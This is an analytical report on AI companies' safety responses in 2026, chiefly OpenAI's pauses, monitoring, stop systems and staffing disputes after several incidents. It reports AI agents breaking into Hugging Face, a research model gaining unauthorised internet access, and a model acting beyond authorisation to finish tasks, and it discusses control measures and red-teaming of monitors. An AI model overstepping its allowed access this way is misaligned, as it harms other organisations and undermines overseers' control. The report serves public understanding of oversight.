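| Date (2026) | Events | Statements | Documented changes in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies call for ways to slow automated AI development | OpenAI halts some research runs |
| August | OpenAI finds that its Astra model may have "Critical" hacking ability; Meta discloses an incident of its own | OpenAI promises to demand stronger evidence of alignment; Anthropic argues that it needs no pause | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and widens its monitoring |
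| Early and mid-September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Sam Altman raises a joint pause with rivals; Microsoft publishes a draft code of conduct | OpenAI releases Astra with stronger safeguards; Microsoft has not yet used its draft in training |
| 20 September to 1 October | An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | OpenAI describes safety cases as a goal | OpenAI pauses its most capable models and holds back GPT-6.1 Astra |
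| October | OpenAI confirms that it fired three safety researchers; the head of its safety reports resigns | Yoshua Bengio asks safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies | – |
| November | California sues OpenAI | OpenAI publishes *Managing frontier AI risk* | Training without internet access, a central system for stopping models, and reviews between stages |
| Early December | Members of Congress have three major proposals on advanced AI, none of them law | – | – |

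### The first pause

On 18 August, OpenAI explained its first slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The reasons were the break-in and Astra, an unreleased model that OpenAI thought might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's main document on severe risks. *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, confirmed that it had. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

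Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It let them resume one by one as they met new security rules. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer.

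Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller-scale training, other research and product work during the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, adds that on 28 August, ten days after announcing the slowdown, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. This need not contradict the announcement, because the new model may have been at an earlier stage of training than the run on hold, but it means that OpenAI had slowed only part of its research on more capable models.

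OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. The new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the models it covers, but that figure does not show how much of OpenAI's whole budget went to safety.

OpenAI also gave safety and alignment experiments priority in moving to its more secure systems, so they could resume while other work waited. This is the clearest change in research priorities in the August announcement. Most of the other changes affected how researchers ran their experiments, and OpenAI did not name any research question it had taken up or dropped because of the break-in.

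### A second pause and the November rules

On 20 September an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives OpenAI's timeline. Automated monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to check it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work.

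A month earlier, OpenAI had written that it expected staff to pause the activity behind an alert if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. The September alert may not have fallen under that rule. If it did, the company missed its published target by a wide margin, although the monitoring worked quickly.

OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1, a new version of Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The company moved on to a later version, which it announced in November in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so customers waited only weeks for an improved model.

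On the day of the delay, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power use similar documents. OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework for them.

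OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, made the procedures more definite. It divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff, and public release. Staff must review the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Once employees use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, and OpenAI then depends more on tests of the model's behaviour. Outside testers also examine its most capable models before release.

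OpenAI's existing advisory group may check decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. 日本時事新聞 reports that any employee can propose disclosing an incident and that, if people disagree, the advisory group decides. This gives staff a formal way to raise a concern, but the final decision stays inside OpenAI.

### What outsiders can confirm

Anyone can check when OpenAI published a document or released a model, but outsiders cannot see whether it paused a training run. OpenAI is also the only public source for the 35-second limit and for the order in which experiments moved to the new systems. Its account may well be accurate, and it disclosed the embarrassing September failure, but the public has to take its word for most of the details.

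Monitoring is a partial exception. In October, the evaluator METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that outside testers had found gaps in the company's monitoring. OpenAI later widened the coverage of that monitoring.

There is much less evidence about budgets and hiring. Without regular figures for safety spending, outsiders cannot tell whether it rose or fell after July. Job advertisements would be the quickest substitute. An investigator could count the safety jobs that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta advertised before and after July, as a share of all their technical jobs, and then check how many they filled. A similar comparison of grants to outside researchers would have to exclude grants the companies promised before the break-in.

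Google DeepMind might serve as the comparison group because it was not among the companies linked to the recent security incidents. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), an article dated 10 August on the US congressman's website, names those companies as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Meta's model hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up a test incorrectly. But Google DeepMind's managers read the same news and may have hired more safety staff too, which would hide part of the effect.

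### People who left and people who stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 September after three years of research on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Researchers had left with similar warnings before, but this time senior colleagues who stayed agreed in public. Nolan quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that the more senior employees were, the more they worried.

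Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about ten days before Coxon. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton announced a move to METR and argued that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. In early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

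OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Washenko reported the dismissals on 1 October in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* (2026). The company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and denied punishing them for speaking out. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its short-term interests. OpenAI has not said exactly what they did, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right.

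On 8 October, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped make modern AI possible, urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies (Bengio 2026, in the magazine Transformer). Two weeks earlier, he had warned the UN Security Council about the incidents. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to release.

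Bengio also wrote that the companies had given safety research a lower priority, but he cited no staffing or budget figures. He has an interest in the outcome because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to recruit such researchers. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. If researchers move there, the funding and his appeal will both be plausible reasons.

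Such a transfer can change what a person works on, as it did when Benton went from safety research inside a company to assessing companies from outside. Benton moved before Bengio's appeal, so the appeal cannot have caused the move. To measure the appeal's effect, an investigator could list the safety researchers at each company in September 2026 and compare their departures over the next year with those of other technical staff. Stock options complicate the comparison. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, and some employees may stay until they can sell their own.

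### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models in September, before using it to train any of them. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that the code ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft intends to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

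Microsoft's draft code is so far only a statement, but its timing could make it a good test of whether published language affects training. OpenAI described most of its new rules after it had begun to apply them, so it is hard to know what the descriptions added. Researchers can measure how often Microsoft's current models break rules to finish a task, then repeat the test on models trained with the final code. They would also need to test other companies' models, because the whole industry has reasons to reduce this behaviour.

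In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced models like powerful insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. He wanted an authorised person always to be able to stop a model mid-task. His proposals repeat the draft's emphasis on human control but do not show that Microsoft has trained a model differently.

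### Why OpenAI changed its procedures

The incidents themselves best explain OpenAI's pauses. Immediately after agents used the internet to attack another company, OpenAI halted runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It began the second pause after another model got online. Both the timing and the content of the pauses fit this explanation. The incidents also influenced the company's language. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI cites the break-in as a reason for stronger safety standards across the industry.

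Yet companies with incidents of their own reacted differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Nolan wrote three weeks later that both companies had taken steps to pause training during their investigations, so Anthropic may have changed its position or paused something narrower. Anthropic's incidents were also less severe than the attack on Hugging Face, and Benton attributed the lower severity partly to luck.

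Legal exposure probably affected OpenAI's publications before it affected its conduct. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a separate framework explaining how its practices fitted new rules in California and the European Union. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* two days later, but the pauses and the system for stopping models predated the lawsuit. Its lawyers could still have expected a suit since July. Congress had imposed no new duties by 4 December, when Transformer reviewed the federal proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

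Competition law can also discourage restraint. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman had told a staff meeting about the possibility of a voluntary pause alongside rival companies. Benton points out that companies that agreed to hold back together would risk breaking that law.

Outside audits gave OpenAI a specific reason to widen its monitoring, but the company had already begun doing so in August because of the break-in and Astra. Its records of the testers' findings and the dates of changes to the system could show which changes the audits caused. Commercial pressures may also have mattered. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra led OpenAI to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company short of chips gives up less revenue by postponing a training run, because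 it can use the capacity to serve customers.

### Promises that staff and critics could use

The best evidence that earlier language mattered is a clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The clause requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the Critical level at that stage, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level, and it then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. For other advanced models, it required monitoring only during reinforcement learning and evaluations.

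The clause explains this difference better than the break-in does, because the clause ties extra safeguards to the level a model reaches, and a different model had carried out the break-in. OpenAI might have taken the same precaution without the clause, since evidence that a model can hack well-protected systems is alarming enough. Minutes of the August decision would help settle this if they showed whether anyone cited the framework to argue for the new rule. Altman did appeal to earlier commitments in public, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety.

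A company can also withdraw a promise before it has to keep it. Anthropic once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it weakened that language in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) describes the change as removing a pledge to halt development if Anthropic could not control the risks. By August, critics could accuse the company of retreating from its promise but not of breaking it, because it was no longer in force.

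OpenAI's clause may change as well. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The new version could be stricter and extend the safeguards to less dangerous models, or looser and leave more to managers' judgement. It will be easy to compare the two texts once the new one is out, but much harder to find out how OpenAI applies it.

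Staff and critics used several kinds of earlier statements against the companies. Benton cited the 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by the companies' heads. Bengio repeated Altman's remark to the Security Council that "we have a choice in front of us" and argued that the companies' chief executives had not acted as though they believed it. General statements like these can embarrass a company but do not commit it to any particular action.

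The three dismissed researchers made a more precise demand, urging OpenAI to keep its promise to allow independent safety monitors inside the company. Outsiders can verify this promise more easily than OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power, because the monitors could confirm their own access. But the researchers made the demand after losing their jobs, and they feared that the dismissals had made their former colleagues less willing to speak. If they are right, fewer people inside OpenAI may be prepared to point out when it breaks its public promises.
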